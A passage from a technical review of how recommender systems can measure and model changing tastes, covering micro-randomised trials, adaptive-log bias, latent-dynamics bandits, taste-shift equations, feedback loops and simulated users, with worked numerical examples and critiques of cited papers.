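Health researchers have developed this approach furthest, in micro-randomised trials such as the workplace trial aimed at reducing sitting. As *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) explains, these trials record an outcome soon after each random assignment. For example, the outcome might be whether someone stands up within half an hour of a prompt.

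*Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) defines the quantity that such a trial estimates, the causal excursion effect. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments* (2025) extends the definition to several treatments, which could stand for several genres. Leaving out some notation, the effect of treatment k at time t is

E[outcome if k comes at t] − E[outcome if the reference treatment comes at t],

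where E is an average over people and over the histories that the trial's own random draws produce. If the outcome comes several rounds later, both averages assume the reference treatment in the rounds between. A researcher can also calculate the effect for a particular situation, such as people who haven't seen the genre for five rounds.

The effect is an average over the trial's histories, so it depends on how often the trial delivers each treatment. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) stresses that the effect of departing from one schedule can be very different from the effect of departing from another. For example, suppose a reader always rates drama 6 but satiates on comedy, which they rate 7 when it is fresh, with λ at 0.5 and γ at 0.8. If the trial shows comedy in one round out of five, its average rating settles at 6.6, which is 0.6 above drama.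 If the trial shows comedy in four rounds out of five, the average settles at 5.4, which is 0.6 below it.

Both results are correct. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) explains that the sign indicates whether to deliver a treatment more or less often than the trial did. Here, the results together support showing more comedy than the sparse trial did and less than the dense one did. Treating either figure as the reader's fixed liking for comedy would lead to the wrong schedule.

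### When ratings decide what comes next

In an adaptive sequence, what people are shown depends on what they already like. Suppose 100 people always rate comedy 8 and another 100 always rate it 4. An algorithm shows everyone one comedy, then shows a second only to those who rated the first one 8. The average rating is 6 for the first comedy and 8 for the second, so exposure appears to have raised liking by two points, although nobody's taste changed. Researchers face the same problem on a larger scale when they try to separate habit from lasting differences between people using platform logs.

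Some randomness in the algorithm can correct this if the platform records the probability of each recommendation. Suppose the algorithm shows the second comedy to 90% of the fans and 10% of the others. The log then holds 90 ratings of 8 and 10 ratings of 4, with an average of 7.6. Weighting each rating by one over its probability of being in the log makes each group count as 100 people. The weighted average is 6 again, which accurately shows no change.

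The four algorithms in the comics experiment differ in how far they allow this. After any given set of ratings, the upper-confidence-bound rule always picks the same series, so the log contains no alternative choice to compare it with. ε-greedy gave each series that was not in the lead a 2% chance per round. That amounts to about 3.6 comics per reader, or roughly 150 across all 41 readers, and each would need a weight of 50. Estimates from so few heavily weighted ratings would be very noisy. Thompson sampling also chooses at random, but its probability of choosing a series with low early ratings can become tiny.

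Without such randomness, the researcher has to rely on a model of the person. If the model is right and includes everything that influenced both the ratings and the choices, an adaptive log can still give good estimates, but the log alone usually can't show whether the model is right.

### How much the items have to vary

Even a sequence of recommendations that ignores the ratings can vary too little to identify how tastes change. Engineers who estimate how a system works from its inputs and outputs call sufficient variation "persistence of excitation". *Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations* (Sattar, Jedra and Dean, 2024) gives conditions for it when each recommendation both shifts a hidden taste and determines which part of that taste the rating measures.

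In this model, a rating depends on products of the current item's features with the features of each earlier item. With p features and a memory of L rounds, there are p²L products, each with an unknown coefficient. Least squares can determine all the coefficients only if no product is an exact linear combination of the others in the data.

The comics sequences fall far short of this. Suppose the expected rating of each series depends on which series filled each of the last five places. Each of the five series needs a baseline and, for each place, four numbers to compare the five series that could have filled it, which makes 5 × (1 + 5 × 4) = 105 numbers. After the first five comics, CYCLE has only five different situations, because the current series determines all its predecessors. REPEAT has 25, mostly around the changes from one block to the next. Together they can determine at most 30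 combinations of the 105 numbers, however many people take part.

A random sequence eventually produces every situation, so it can reveal all 105. That would still take data from several sessions, because one session gives only 45 ratings with a full history of five comics. Another option is to assume a simpler model, such as the satiation model, which has three numbers per series. Blocks are varied enough to estimate these numbers if the ratings are accurate, but they can't reveal whether the model left out something important, such as an effect of one series on another.

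Sattar and colleagues put a size on the error. Let m be the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix that sums up the products over all rounds. It measures how much the data vary in the direction in which they vary least. For any sequence fixed in advance with m above zero, the total error in the coefficients is, with probability at least 1 − q and up to a constant factor, no more than

[√(p²L × noise / q) + R × √(T − L)] / √m.

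Here T is the number of rounds, and the noise term combines random variation in the ratings with random drift in taste. R covers the influence of items more than L rounds back, which shrinks exponentially as L grows. Taste must also be stable, meaning the influence of any one item eventually fades. If m is zero, as for a pure rotation, the fit has no unique answer and the bound doesn't apply.

For random items, the researcher no longer has to check m after the fact. If each item is an independent draw whose features average zero and vary equally in every direction, m is at least (T − L)/4 with high probability once T is large enough. With L long enough to make R negligible, the error is then at most of the order of

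√(p²L × noise / (q × (T − L))).

Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many rounds. Doubling the number of features doubles this part of the error, before any change in the noise term. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the researcher demands more certainty. Cutting the chance of failure from 10% to 1% makes the bound about three times as large, because the proof allows for occasional extreme noise.

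It is less clear how many rounds are "large enough". Sattar and colleagues would like the requirement to be proportional to p²L, the number of coefficients, but their proof for bounded features requires roughly L² times as many rounds. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity*, a later tutorial by Sattar, Jedra and colleagues (2026), gives a general version of the condition. It covers features that depend on one another over a limited number of rounds. The features need not be bounded, but the result requires assumptions about their averages, spread and fourth moments.

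The fixed-sequence bound applies to CYCLE, REPEAT and random draws, but not to a log from Thompson sampling. Its proof holds the whole sequence of items fixed and assumes that the noise keeps its usual average and spread. In an adaptive log, a later recommendation carries information about the noise in an earlier rating. For example, a comedy that gets a high rating by chance can lead to more comedy recommendations. The 2024 paper therefore goes too far when it describes the bound as valid however the data were collected.

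### Finding out what one already likes

A change in behaviour may reflect a change in liking or noise, but it could also mean that people are discovering tastes they had all along. *How do you know you won't like it* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer whose taste never changes but who doesn't know what it is. After each experience, she compares her enjoyment with what she expected and revises her estimates with a least-squares fit to everything she has consumed so far.

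Her estimates can shift even for things she hasn't just tried. In one of the paper's examples, she has tried each of four goods once alone, and also the pairs 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. She now tries good 1 alone and enjoys it one point more than expected. By the paper's formula, her estimate rises by 0.38 for good 1 and falls by 0.15 for good 2, because the new experience suggests that good 2 contributed less to her enjoyment the time she had both. A researcher who asked her about good 2 before and after would see her opinion of it drop, even though she hadn't tried it again and her taste hadn't changed.

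Like the researcher, a consumer needs variety to learn her tastes. Della Lena and colleagues prove that her estimates approach her true taste only if her experiences keep adding information in every direction of the space of goods. If she always hears two songs together, she can't learn which one she likes. Trying goods one at a time and equally often gives the smallest possible total squared error, σ²n²/t for n goods and t experiences, where σ² is the variance of the noise in her enjoyment.

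Bundles can stop a listener from learning altogether. Suppose two kinds of song are each worth 1 to her, but she believes they are worth 0.9 and 1.2. She expects a playlist with two songs of the first kind and one of the second to be worth 2 × 0.9 + 1.2 = 3, and on average it is, so she has no reason to correct either mistake.

Discovery can also look like satiation. If this listener chooses for herself, she picks the song she believes is worth 1.2, is disappointed, and lowers her estimate. She doesn't try the other song, which she underrates. Across many such people, interest in the songs they choose falls with exposure, even though no one has tired of them. If the songs were assigned at random, people would also hear the ones they underrate, and their interest in those would rise.

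Several designs could separate discovery from a change in taste. The most direct is to ask people how much they expect to like an item before they try it, and how much they liked it afterwards. In the model of Della Lena and colleagues, only the expectations change, moving towards the later ratings. If exposure changes taste, the ratings themselves change. A rise in ratings among people whose first experience matched their expectations would be evidence for the mere-exposure effect, because those people had no mistaken expectations for discovery to correct.

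The order of items can also help distinguish learning from satiation. A consumer who is learning her tastes bases her estimates on what she experienced and how much she enjoyed it, not on the sequence, so people should end up with the same expectations on average whether items are rotated or shown in blocks. Satiation should instead lower their liking for whatever they have just seen a lot of. Repeating the questions after a week would also help, because satiation should have faded by then, while people should still mostly know their own tastes.

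None of these tests is conclusive. People remember recent experiences better, so a forgetful learner's estimates would depend on the order of exposure. Expectations may also affect enjoyment, so ratings could change during pure discovery. Getting to know a comic's characters may make its jokes funnier, which is hard to class as either discovering a taste or acquiring one.

### What each design can identify

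The table assumes unlimited participants, so chance differences between groups disappear.

| Design | What it can identify | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| One rotation | Each arm's average rating in that rotation | Liking, and the effect of the arms that always come before |
| One set of blocks | Satiation rates, if the satiation model is right and nothing else changes | Satiation, tiredness and differences between items |
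| Rotation and blocks, with people assigned by chance | Whether order matters, and both satiation parameters from the rating curves if the model is right | Effects of pull count and item quality, and effects of one arm on another |
| Crossover between rotation and blocks | The average effect of order, with much less noise | That effect and carryover between the halves, if the break is too short |
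| Carryover-balanced orders | Liking for each arm, and the effect of the arm just before it | Effects that last for several rounds |
| Random order of arms and items | Effects of spacing, pull count and recent history | Discovery and changed taste, if the data are only choices |
| Adaptive order without random choices | Little, unless the model of the person is right | Liking, mood and exposure |
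| Adaptive order with known probabilities | The same effects as a random order, with more noise, if every arm keeps a real chance | Discovery and changed taste, if the data are only choices |
| Random order, with expectations before, ratings after and a later retest | Whether expectations or enjoyment changed, and whether the change lasted | Changed taste and the influence of expectations on enjoyment |

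## Learning a hidden state of taste from random recommendations

Random sequences of recommendations can reveal how earlier items affect later ratings. Choi, Sattar and colleagues (2025), in *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics*, use this in a bandit algorithm that recommends at random for a while, estimates how each item shifts the person's taste, and then plans the remaining recommendations. Every item acts on the same hidden state, whereas each arm in a rebounding bandit has its own satiation score, so a recommendation can also change how much the person likes similar items.

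### The model

Each item is a list u of p features, with values between −1 and 1. The hidden state x is a list of n numbers. In round t,

rating = uₜ · (C xₜ) + noise,

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + noise.

The dot stands for the multiply-and-add step of matrix factorisation, so C xₜ is a taste vector, but one that moves. The algorithm doesn't know the three matrices:

- B sets how far each feature of the current item pushes each part of the state.
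- A sets how much of the state carries over to the next round, and how its parts affect one another.
- C turns the state into a liking for each feature.

The state starts at zero, and a rating of zero is neutral. Choi and colleagues also assume that A is stable, meaning that its spectral radius ρ is below 1. In the long run, the effect of any one item is therefore multiplied by about ρ each round, so it fades.

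### Three rounds by hand

Suppose there are two features. The first is 1 for a comedy and −1 for a drama, and the second is 1 for a political item and −1 for a non-political one. The state is simply the person's taste for comedy and for politics, and half of it carries over each round. A comedy lowers the taste for comedy by 0.4, and a political item raises the taste for politics by 0.6. Dramas and non-political items do the opposite. Without noise, three rounds might go like this:

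| Round | Item | Taste for comedy and politics beforehand | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Political comedy (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Non-political comedy (1, −1) | −0.4 and 0.6 | −1.0 |
| 2 | Political drama (−1, 1) | −0.6 and −0.3 | 0.3 |

The last rating is the sum of two effects. The political comedy adds 0.5, because it made the person keener on politics and less keen on comedy, both of which raise the rating of a political drama. It would have added 1.0 a round earlier, but half of that has faded. The non-political comedy subtracts 0.2.

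In symbols, the expected rating in round 2 is

u₂ · (CB u₁) + u₂ · (CAB u₀),

and each older item brings in one more factor of A. The matrices CB, CAB, CA²B and so on, called Markov parameters, are tables with p rows and p columns. Row i, column j of the first table is the effect of feature j in the last item on liking for feature i now. In the example each feature affects only itself, but the tables could also record that political items put someone off comedy.

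### From random items to a plan

The algorithm has four steps.

1. For H rounds, it sets every feature to 1 or −1 by the toss of a coin.
2. By least squares, it estimates the coefficients of the p²L products of the current item's features with those of the last L items. These coefficients are the entries of the first L tables.
3. It treats effects older than L rounds as zero and looks for the sequence with the highest predicted total over the remaining rounds.
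4. It shows that sequence to the end and ignores any further ratings.

The coin tosses make the products uncorrelated with one another, so the regression can estimate their effects separately. But they require an item for every combination of features, and a real catalogue has few items for some combinations, such as violent films suitable for small children. Its features would therefore be correlated, and the algorithm would need more ratings.

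The regression does not determine A, B and C uniquely. Doubling every number in the state and halving C would leave all ratings unchanged, so Sattar and colleagues can recover the matrices only up to relabellings of this kind. A designer therefore can't identify one hidden number as boredom. The plan doesn't depend on doing so, because the tables alone determine the expected rating of every item in any sequence.

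### Why the best sequence is hard to find

In the example, every item in the best long sequence is political, and the items alternate between comedy and drama. The sequence earns about 1.47 per round once the state has settled. Finding such a sequence is much harder when many features interact.

Choi and colleagues prove that the planner need only consider feature values of 1 and −1. The expected total is linear in each feature when everything else is held fixed, so one of the two extremes is always at least as good as any value between them. That still leaves about 10⁷⁵ possible sequences for five features and fifty rounds. Choosing signs to maximise a sum of pairwise products is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

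That doesn't prove that these particular planning problems are all hard. Once the algorithm ignores effects older than L rounds, it could find the exact optimum by working forward through the session and storing the best sequence so far for each possible ordering of items in the last L rounds. It would have to store about 260,000 sequences with two features and L = 9, which an ordinary computer can manage, but about 10¹⁵ with five features and L = 10.

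Choi and colleagues instead use Goemans and Williamson's 1995 relaxation. It replaces each sign with an arrow of length 1 in a space of many dimensions, and the product of two signs with the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A computer can solve this relaxed problem efficiently. The algorithm then cuts the space in two with a random plane through the origin, sets the signs to 1 for arrows on one side and −1 for arrows on the other, and keeps the best result of several cuts.

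When the problem is to split a network in two so as to cut as many links as possible, this method averages at least 87.8% of the optimum. The guarantee is weaker here because some effects are negative. The expected total is at least 0.878 times the optimum, minus 0.122 times the sum of the absolute values of all the pairwise effects. For a long sequence in the comedy example, this guarantees about 71% of the optimum. If the optimum is less than about 14% of the sum, the bound is negative and therefore useless.

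The method did much better than that in simulations with two features and up to 16 rounds, which were small enough to check every sequence. Its totals were very close to the optimum. A simpler method, which starts from random signs and keeps changing them to raise the total, fell further behind as the sequences got longer.

### Regret of order T^(2/3)

Choi and colleagues measure regret against the best sequence that someone who knew A, B and C could fix in advance. The comparison starts from the first round, unlike the one for rebounding bandits, so regret includes all the harm that exploration does. The coin-toss items used for exploration have an expected rating of zero. Exploration and estimation error trade off as they do in Explore-Estimate-Plan, so H should be about T^(2/3), and regret is also of that order, ignoring logarithmic factors.

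The proof assumes that the algorithm finds the best sequence for its estimates. If the relaxation lost even 1% of the reward in every round, regret would grow in proportion to T. The benchmark also can't adjust to ratings. In this model a person's taste drifts at random as well as in response to items, so an algorithm that detected the random changes from ratings and adjusted its recommendations could beat the benchmark. Choi and colleagues leave such algorithms to future work.

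All the data are simulated. In the main test, with two features, three hidden numbers and a ρ of 0.3, regret grew at close to the predicted rate. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, while a feature of one item changed the next rating by about 1. In further tests with ρ from 0.1 to 0.9, the best exploration period was the shortest one tried, about 63 of 1,500 rounds, which suggests that learning took unusually few rounds because the ratings had almost no noise.

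### Learning in blocks

Explore-then-commit does not choose recommendations to please the person while it explores, and it stops learning once it commits. *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (Hwang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same model but combines the two phases.

The algorithm chooses items in blocks. The first L ratings in a block depend partly on items from the previous block, so the algorithm leaves those ratings out of its regression. Each later rating depends on the last L items, which are all in the current block, and its expected value is close to a weighted sum of the p²L unknown coefficients. After each block, the algorithm updates its estimates and picks the next block by maximizing the predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, like an upper-confidence-bound rule that treats each possible block as an arm.

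Treating blocks as arms works only because the dynamics are stable. Ignoring effects older than L rounds causes an error proportional to ρ^L, which is tiny if L is large enough. Each block then affects only the first rounds of the next, so repeating one good block gives nearly as much reward as the best long sequence.

Stability also helps with a problem of adaptive sequences. A random shift in someone's taste raises their ratings, which influence the choice of the next block, and part of the shift remains when they rate that block, so an ordinary analysis of the noise would fail. But the leftover shift shrinks at the same rate as the rest of the state, so Hwang and colleagues can bound it and still prove that their estimates are reliable.

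Regret is then of order √T, again ignoring logarithms. For 1,000 rounds, √T is about 32 and T^(2/3) is 100, but the constants also matter. They are much larger when taste changes slowly. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.95 multiplies the terms in the bound by 13 to 26.

Hwang and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated people with three features and four hidden numbers. It collected reward faster than explore-then-commit when ρ was 0.3 and, more clearly, when ρ was 0.95. It also did better in a simulation where items affected ratings only after a delay.

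These tests differ from the theory in two ways. The proof assumes that the algorithm always finds the best block, but the tests use a local search that flips one feature at a time, similar to the method that did poorly for Choi and colleagues. The theory also requires a long memory when effects fade slowly. With ρ at 0.95 and 1,000 rounds, L should be about 67, but the test with that ρ used 8. After eight rounds, the slowest-fading effects still have two-thirds of their strength. The good results are encouraging, but they don't confirm the theorem.

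### How many ratings one person would have to give

With five features and a memory of ten items, the regression has 5² × 10 = 250 unknown coefficients for one person. In the simulations by Choi and colleagues, the error peaked when there were as many usable ratings as unknowns, because the regression could then fit all the noise. Here the peak would come at 260 ratings, since the first ten lack a full history. That is about five times the fifty ratings that the comics experiment collected from each reader.

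Choi and colleagues give an explicit number of ratings that ensures the data vary enough for the regression. For 250 unknowns and 90% confidence, it is about 6.6 million. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer ratings should be sufficient.

For a more realistic estimate, suppose that ratings vary as they seemed to in the comics experiment. After removing differences between people, the standard deviation of a single rating is about 1.4 points. With N usable ratings and d unknowns, the typical error in a predicted rating is then roughly

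1.4 × √(d / (N − d)).

The table shows how many ratings would bring this error down to 0.3 points, the average gap between the two orders of comics.

| Features | Past items | Unknowns | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 20 | about 460 |
| 3 | 10 | 90 | about 2,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 250 | about 5,700 |
| 20 | 10 | 4,000 | about 91,000 |

Even the third row would take more than a hundred sessions of random recommendations. The last row has only as many features as the smallest matrix-factorisation model Koren describes.

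The regression needs so much data partly because it ignores the structure of the model. If the hidden state has only two numbers, the tables for five features depend on 20 free quantities, no matter how long the memory is. Fitting those quantities directly would take much less data, but the calculation is harder than least squares, and the designer would have to know how many numbers to include in the hidden state.

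### A person with no taste of their own

Because the state starts at zero, the expected first rating is zero for every item. A more serious problem is that flipping the sign of every feature in a sequence leaves all the expected ratings unchanged, because each effect is a product of two features and both change sign. In the comedy example, endless politics and endless non-politics get the same expected ratings. The model therefore can't describe someone who simply prefers comedy to drama. A rebounding bandit can describe such a person because each arm has a base reward.

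Adding a permanent taste to the hidden state is an obvious remedy, but it breaks the stability assumption, because a part of the state that never fades gives A a spectral radius of 1. The permanent taste would also have to start at a nonzero value. When ratings are sums of parts of the state, researchers can sometimes learn the model without strict stability. Sattar and colleagues list as an open question whether this extends to models that multiply the state by the item.

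A simpler remedy is to keep the permanent taste outside the state:

rating = uₜ · (c + C xₜ) + noise,

where c is a fixed taste vector. This adds only p unknowns, and with coin-toss items the new terms are uncorrelated with the existing products. The planner would have to add a term for each item's own appeal, which the relaxation can handle. Neither paper analyses this version, so their regret bounds don't automatically apply to it.

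The model also conflicts with the two-process theory of exposure. Suppose someone's liking for a feature rises over two consecutive exposures and falls after a third. In a model where effects simply add up, liking after the third exposure differs from liking after the second only by the effect of an exposure three rounds old. That effect must be negative, so a single exposure followed by two neutral items would leave liking below where it began. Two-process theory predicts that liking would end above where it began, because the rest removes the tedium and leaves the familiarity. An experimenter could test this with a few short sequences, without estimating 250 coefficients.

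### Pooling ratings from many people

If everyone's taste changed by the same rules, a platform could combine many users' ratings in a single regression. A session of fifty comics gives 40 ratings that each follow a full history of ten items, so about 140 people would provide the 5,700 ratings that one person could hardly give. Both papers analyse a single long sequence, and neither covers pooling ratings across users.

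In the comics experiment, light readers seemed to prefer alternation and heavy readers seemed to prefer blocks, so it may be wrong to assume that everyone follows the same rules. If that difference is real, a model that pools the two groups would predict about a third of the true effect for light readers and an effect in the wrong direction for heavy readers.

The platform could compromise by using the same rules of change for everyone but giving each person their own fixed taste vector c. With five features and 40 ratings, the standard error of each entry of c would be about 0.24 points, which is small enough to detect strong preferences. The platform could also fit separate rules for groups such as daily readers, or start each person at the group's estimates and adjust them as ratings come in. To check whether the shared rules are good enough, it could predict the ratings of people left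 out of the regression and see whether the errors are larger for some kinds of people than for others.

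## Models in which a whole taste profile moves

The hidden-state model of Choi and colleagues could need thousands of ratings from one person. Curmei and colleagues instead take an effect already found in psychology experiments and write it as an equation with only a few unknowns, so there is much less to learn.

Curmei and colleagues' method has four steps. The modeller names a psychological effect and reviews the evidence for it, writes the effect as a rule for how a taste vector moves, works out what the rule predicts, and tests the predictions on data from a working recommender. The researchers took three effects through the first three steps but did not do the fourth, and they say their models need checking against real data before anyone uses them.

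### Three equations

In each equation, x is the person's taste vector, u is the item's list of features, and the expected rating is u · x. The speed γ is between 0 and 1. For mere exposure,

next x = x + γ × (u − x).

Each showing moves the person's taste a fixed share, γ, of the way towards the item. Suppose the two features are comedy and sport, γ is 0.1, and a recommender repeatedly shows the sports item (0, 1) to someone whose taste is (1, 0). Their taste is (0.9, 0.1) after one showing and about (0.35, 0.65) after ten, because 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. Their rating of the sports item therefore rises from 0 to about 0.65 over the ten showings.

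Their rating of a comedy, (1, 0), has meanwhile fallen from 1 to 0.35, although the mere-exposure experiments give no reason to expect people to like other things less. The equation also moves everyone's rating of a repeated item towards u · u, which is 1 here. A keen sports fan with a taste of (0, 3) would rate the item 3 at first and only 1.7 after ten showings, even though the equation is meant to describe liking that grows with exposure.

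Operant conditioning is the tendency to repeat what has been rewarding and avoid what has been unpleasant. Curmei and colleagues assume that people react to surprise:

next x = x + γ × |s| × (sign(s) × u − x),

s = (2/π) × arctan(current rating − average of earlier ratings).

The average gives more weight to recent ratings. The printed formula for s subtracts in the opposite order, which would make s negative for a pleasant surprise. It also omits the factor 2/π that keeps s between −1 and 1.

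A pleasant surprise moves taste towards the item, and an unpleasant one moves it towards the item's opposite, which is usually much further away. Suppose someone's liking for comedy is 0.8, γ is 0.1 and the item is a comedy, (1, 0). Their liking rises by 0.006 if the item beats their expectation by 0.5, but drops by 0.053 if it falls short by the same amount. Curmei and colleagues point out this imbalance and suggest that real users may not react this way.

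Hedonic adaptation is the return of enjoyment to a usual level after a change:

next x = x + γ × (b − x),

where b is a fixed baseline taste. The equation doesn't contain the item at all. Someone whose taste is already at its baseline could hear one song a hundred times without tiring of it. The equation therefore leaves out satiation.

The adaptation equation is more useful combined with mere exposure. If the person with a taste of (1, 0) also has a baseline of (1, 0), and adaptation has a speed of 0.05, endless sport moves their taste to (0.33, 0.67) instead of (0, 1). Together, the two equations give the person a lasting taste, which the hidden-state model lacked.

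### Convergence, wandering and oscillation

Curmei and colleagues simulated people who follow these equations, with up to 5,000 items to recommend. They compared a random rule, a rule that always shows the same item, a greedy rule and a softmax rule. Softmax chooses at random but favours items with higher predicted ratings, and a setting β controls how strongly it favours them.

Under mere exposure, the greedy and constant rules end up repeating one item endlessly, and the person's taste comes to match it. Random recommendations pull the person's taste in every direction, so they end up with weak feelings about everything. With softmax, taste keeps moving around the space of items while ratings stay fairly steady.

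Under operant conditioning, the person's liking for items rises and falls in waves. The greedy rule first finds an item the person likes more than they expected, so their taste moves towards it and the rule shows it again. Their expectations eventually catch up with their ratings. A slightly disappointing showing then lowers their liking, and because expectations fall more slowly than ratings, the next showing disappoints them more. The person ends up bored with everything until their expectations have dropped far enough for another item to exceed them.

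The patterns were much the same when the recommender knew the person's taste exactly, so errors in estimating that taste were not the main cause. A platform could distinguish steady ratings of changing content from waves of interest. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such waves, so the equation may be wrong.

The comics experiment allows a rough version of the missing fourth step. Suppose a reader starts out neutral, γ is 0.1, and each of the five series is a separate feature. The mere-exposure equation predicts an average rating of 0.35 in the REPEAT order and 0.12 in CYCLE, on a scale where 1 is the rating of a reader whose taste has fully shifted toward the series. REPEAT has the higher predicted average for any γ between 0 and 1, because each comic follows more closely on earlier ones from its series. Mere exposure alone therefore can't explain the ratings of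 the light readers, who preferred CYCLE.

### Interests that grow without limit

Curmei and colleagues prove that taste stays within fixed limits under any mix of their three rules, as long as the speeds add up to no more than 1. They criticise other models in which interest can grow without limit.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a person's interest in an item as a number m and the probability that they click on it as 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). A click raises m by a fixed step, and ignoring the item lowers it by the same step. At an interest of 1, the person clicks 73% of the time, so interest rises more often than it falls. With a step of 0.01, interest takes about 280 showings to go from 1 to 3, where the person clicks 95% of the time. Below zero, interest tends to fall because the person ignores the item more often than they click. Jiang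 and colleagues prove that interest in an item shown endlessly goes to plus or minus infinity if its average change away from zero stays above some positive minimum at the extremes.

In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, Thompson sampling and an upper-confidence-bound rule both soon narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most. Random recommendations slowed the process but didn't stop it. They suggest continually adding new items, so that the system can limit how often it shows each one.

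They also say that interest in every simulated item must drift without limit, which is wrong for about half the items. They drew each item's step at random between −0.01 and 0.01. When the step is negative, a click lowers interest and ignoring the item raises it, so interest keeps returning towards zero, much as it would if people got bored.

Curmei and colleagues consider a model implausible if it allows unlimited interest in one kind of content, or if it has people consuming a single type of content almost all the time. The second test is better because m can't be observed directly. A platform would see unlimited interest only as a click rate approaching 100%, and Jiang and colleagues note that their results also hold when interest is confined to a bounded range. Curmei and colleagues' own mere-exposure model fails the second test under the greedy rule, even though its tastes are bounded.

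They criticize a 2021 model by Kalimeris and colleagues more strongly, because in that model the system's estimate of someone's taste changes the taste directly. A real person is affected only by what the system shows them.

### A recommender that keeps tastes moving

Curmei and colleagues also use mere exposure to show how a recommender could score well by pushing people's tastes around. Their "persistent" recommender works like softmax but shows only items that lie in the direction in which the person's estimated taste has just moved. If x̂ is the current estimate, an item is eligible only if

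u · (x̂ now − x̂ one round earlier) > 0.

Someone whose taste has just shifted from comedy towards sport gets more items on the sport side, and these shift their taste further. In the simulation, with two features and 1,000 items, the person's taste circled through the space of items faster than under softmax.

The researchers measured engagement by the average rating and diversity by entropy, which is highest when the person has consumed all items equally often. They prove that when tastes are fixed, no rule achieves more diversity than softmax at the same level of engagement. The persistent rule did worse than softmax in that case, but it did better on both measures when tastes moved by mere exposure with γ at 0.1.

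It does well on engagement because each item suits the taste that the previous items just produced, and on diversity because the person's taste eventually passes through most of the catalogue. Entropy over the whole period can't distinguish this from consistently varied viewing. Someone who watches only westerns in January, only horror in February and a new genre every month after that gets the same score for the year as someone who mixes twelve genres every week.

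Calculating entropy week by week would reveal the difference in this example, but not whether the recommender had caused the changes, since people also move between genres on their own. Curmei and colleagues consider it arguably undesirable to shift tastes deliberately to raise a diversity score, and warn that a real algorithm could do the same in a way that is harder to see.

### People who resist

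In all these models, people take whatever influence the recommender has on them. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model someone who notices their opinion drifting and clicks less. Opinions run from −1 to 1. Leaving out the influence of friends, a click gives

next opinion = α × original opinion + β × current opinion + (1 − α − β) × recommendation.

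If the person doesn't click, the recommendation gets no weight and the other two weights scale up to add to 1. Whenever their opinion ends a round too far from the original, their probability of clicking falls by a fixed factor.

Suppose the person's original opinion is −1, the platform always recommends 1, α is 0.4 and β is 0.1. One click moves their opinion to 0, and one round without clicking brings it back to −0.8. If they tolerate a drift of up to 0.35 and divide by 1.2, every click leads to exactly one cut.

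| Clicks so far | Chance of clicking next time | Average rounds taken |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0 |
| 5 | 36% | 8 |
| 10 | 15% | 29 |
| 20 | 2% | 207 |

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that a person's probability of clicking falls to zero if constant clicking would push them past their limit. Without social influence, the person's opinion then returns to where it started. If their friends keep clicking, the platform still affects the person indirectly, and their opinion may not return all the way.

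People who resist also miss content they would have enjoyed. Suppose a person gives weight λ to the share of items they click on and 1 − λ to how far their opinion has drifted. In the example above, resisting is better in the long run only if λ is below about 0.53.

The model is not based on human data, and its main rule is extreme because the probability of clicking never rises again, even if the platform starts recommending things close to the person's original opinion. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh leave increases in this probability to future work.

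A platform could easily mistake resistance for satiation, because both reduce clicks after repeated exposure. Recommending a different subject could help distinguish them. A reader who is bored with politics should still click on cookery, while a reader who follows the resistance rule would click less on everything.

### Hand-written simulated users

The simulated people in these studies follow whatever equation the researchers gave them, so the simulations can show what an equation implies but can't provide the missing test on real data. Because experiments on people are slow and costly, a more realistic simulator might seem like a way around that problem.

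*RECSIM* (Ie, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) presents Google's tool for building such a simulator from parts. One part describes the items, another describes the person, including hidden traits such as satisfaction, and a third determines which item the person chooses. A transition rule then updates the person's state. In one example, items range from "chocolate", which gets a lot of immediate engagement, to "kale", which gets less but slowly raises satisfaction.

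*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) models a person's interest in a topic as a number from −1 to 1 that changes when they watch a video about that topic. If their interest is 0.5, it has a 75% chance of rising by 0.075 and a 25% chance of falling by the same amount. Under the paper's formula, the step shrinks near the extremes and also near zero. A person whose interest is exactly zero stays neutral, so they can never acquire a taste through exposure, unlike people in the mere-exposure experiments.

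In this simulation, an algorithm that planned ahead earned about 5% more engagement than one that maximised immediate engagement. However, the designers had built in a reason to plan ahead. Higher-quality videos used up less of a person's time budget, and the algorithm could shift people's interests towards topics with better videos. The result shows that the algorithm can exploit these effects when they exist, but does not show that they exist in real viewers.

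Ie and colleagues say that RecSim is not meant to be a "perfect" simulator and that they don't expect anyone to deploy policies learned in it. The survey *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes the user models in RecSim and similar toolkits as "overly simplistic".

### Language models in the role of users

Researchers have since begun using language models to simulate users. The model takes a description of a person and their history, then outputs what that person would click, skip or buy. This produces more varied behaviour than a short equation, but a researcher still has to decide how tastes change.

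*PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) again uses equations to make that decision. Each simulated user has three hidden numbers, for mental energy, emotional satisfaction and how well the content fits their self-image. After each item, satisfaction and self-image fit move 35% of the way towards a target, a rule of the same form as the mere-exposure equation. Mental energy rises with an item's appeal and falls with fatigue. Zhang and colleagues fit the simulator's behaviour to real click records, but say that nobody has checked the three numbers against measured psychological states.

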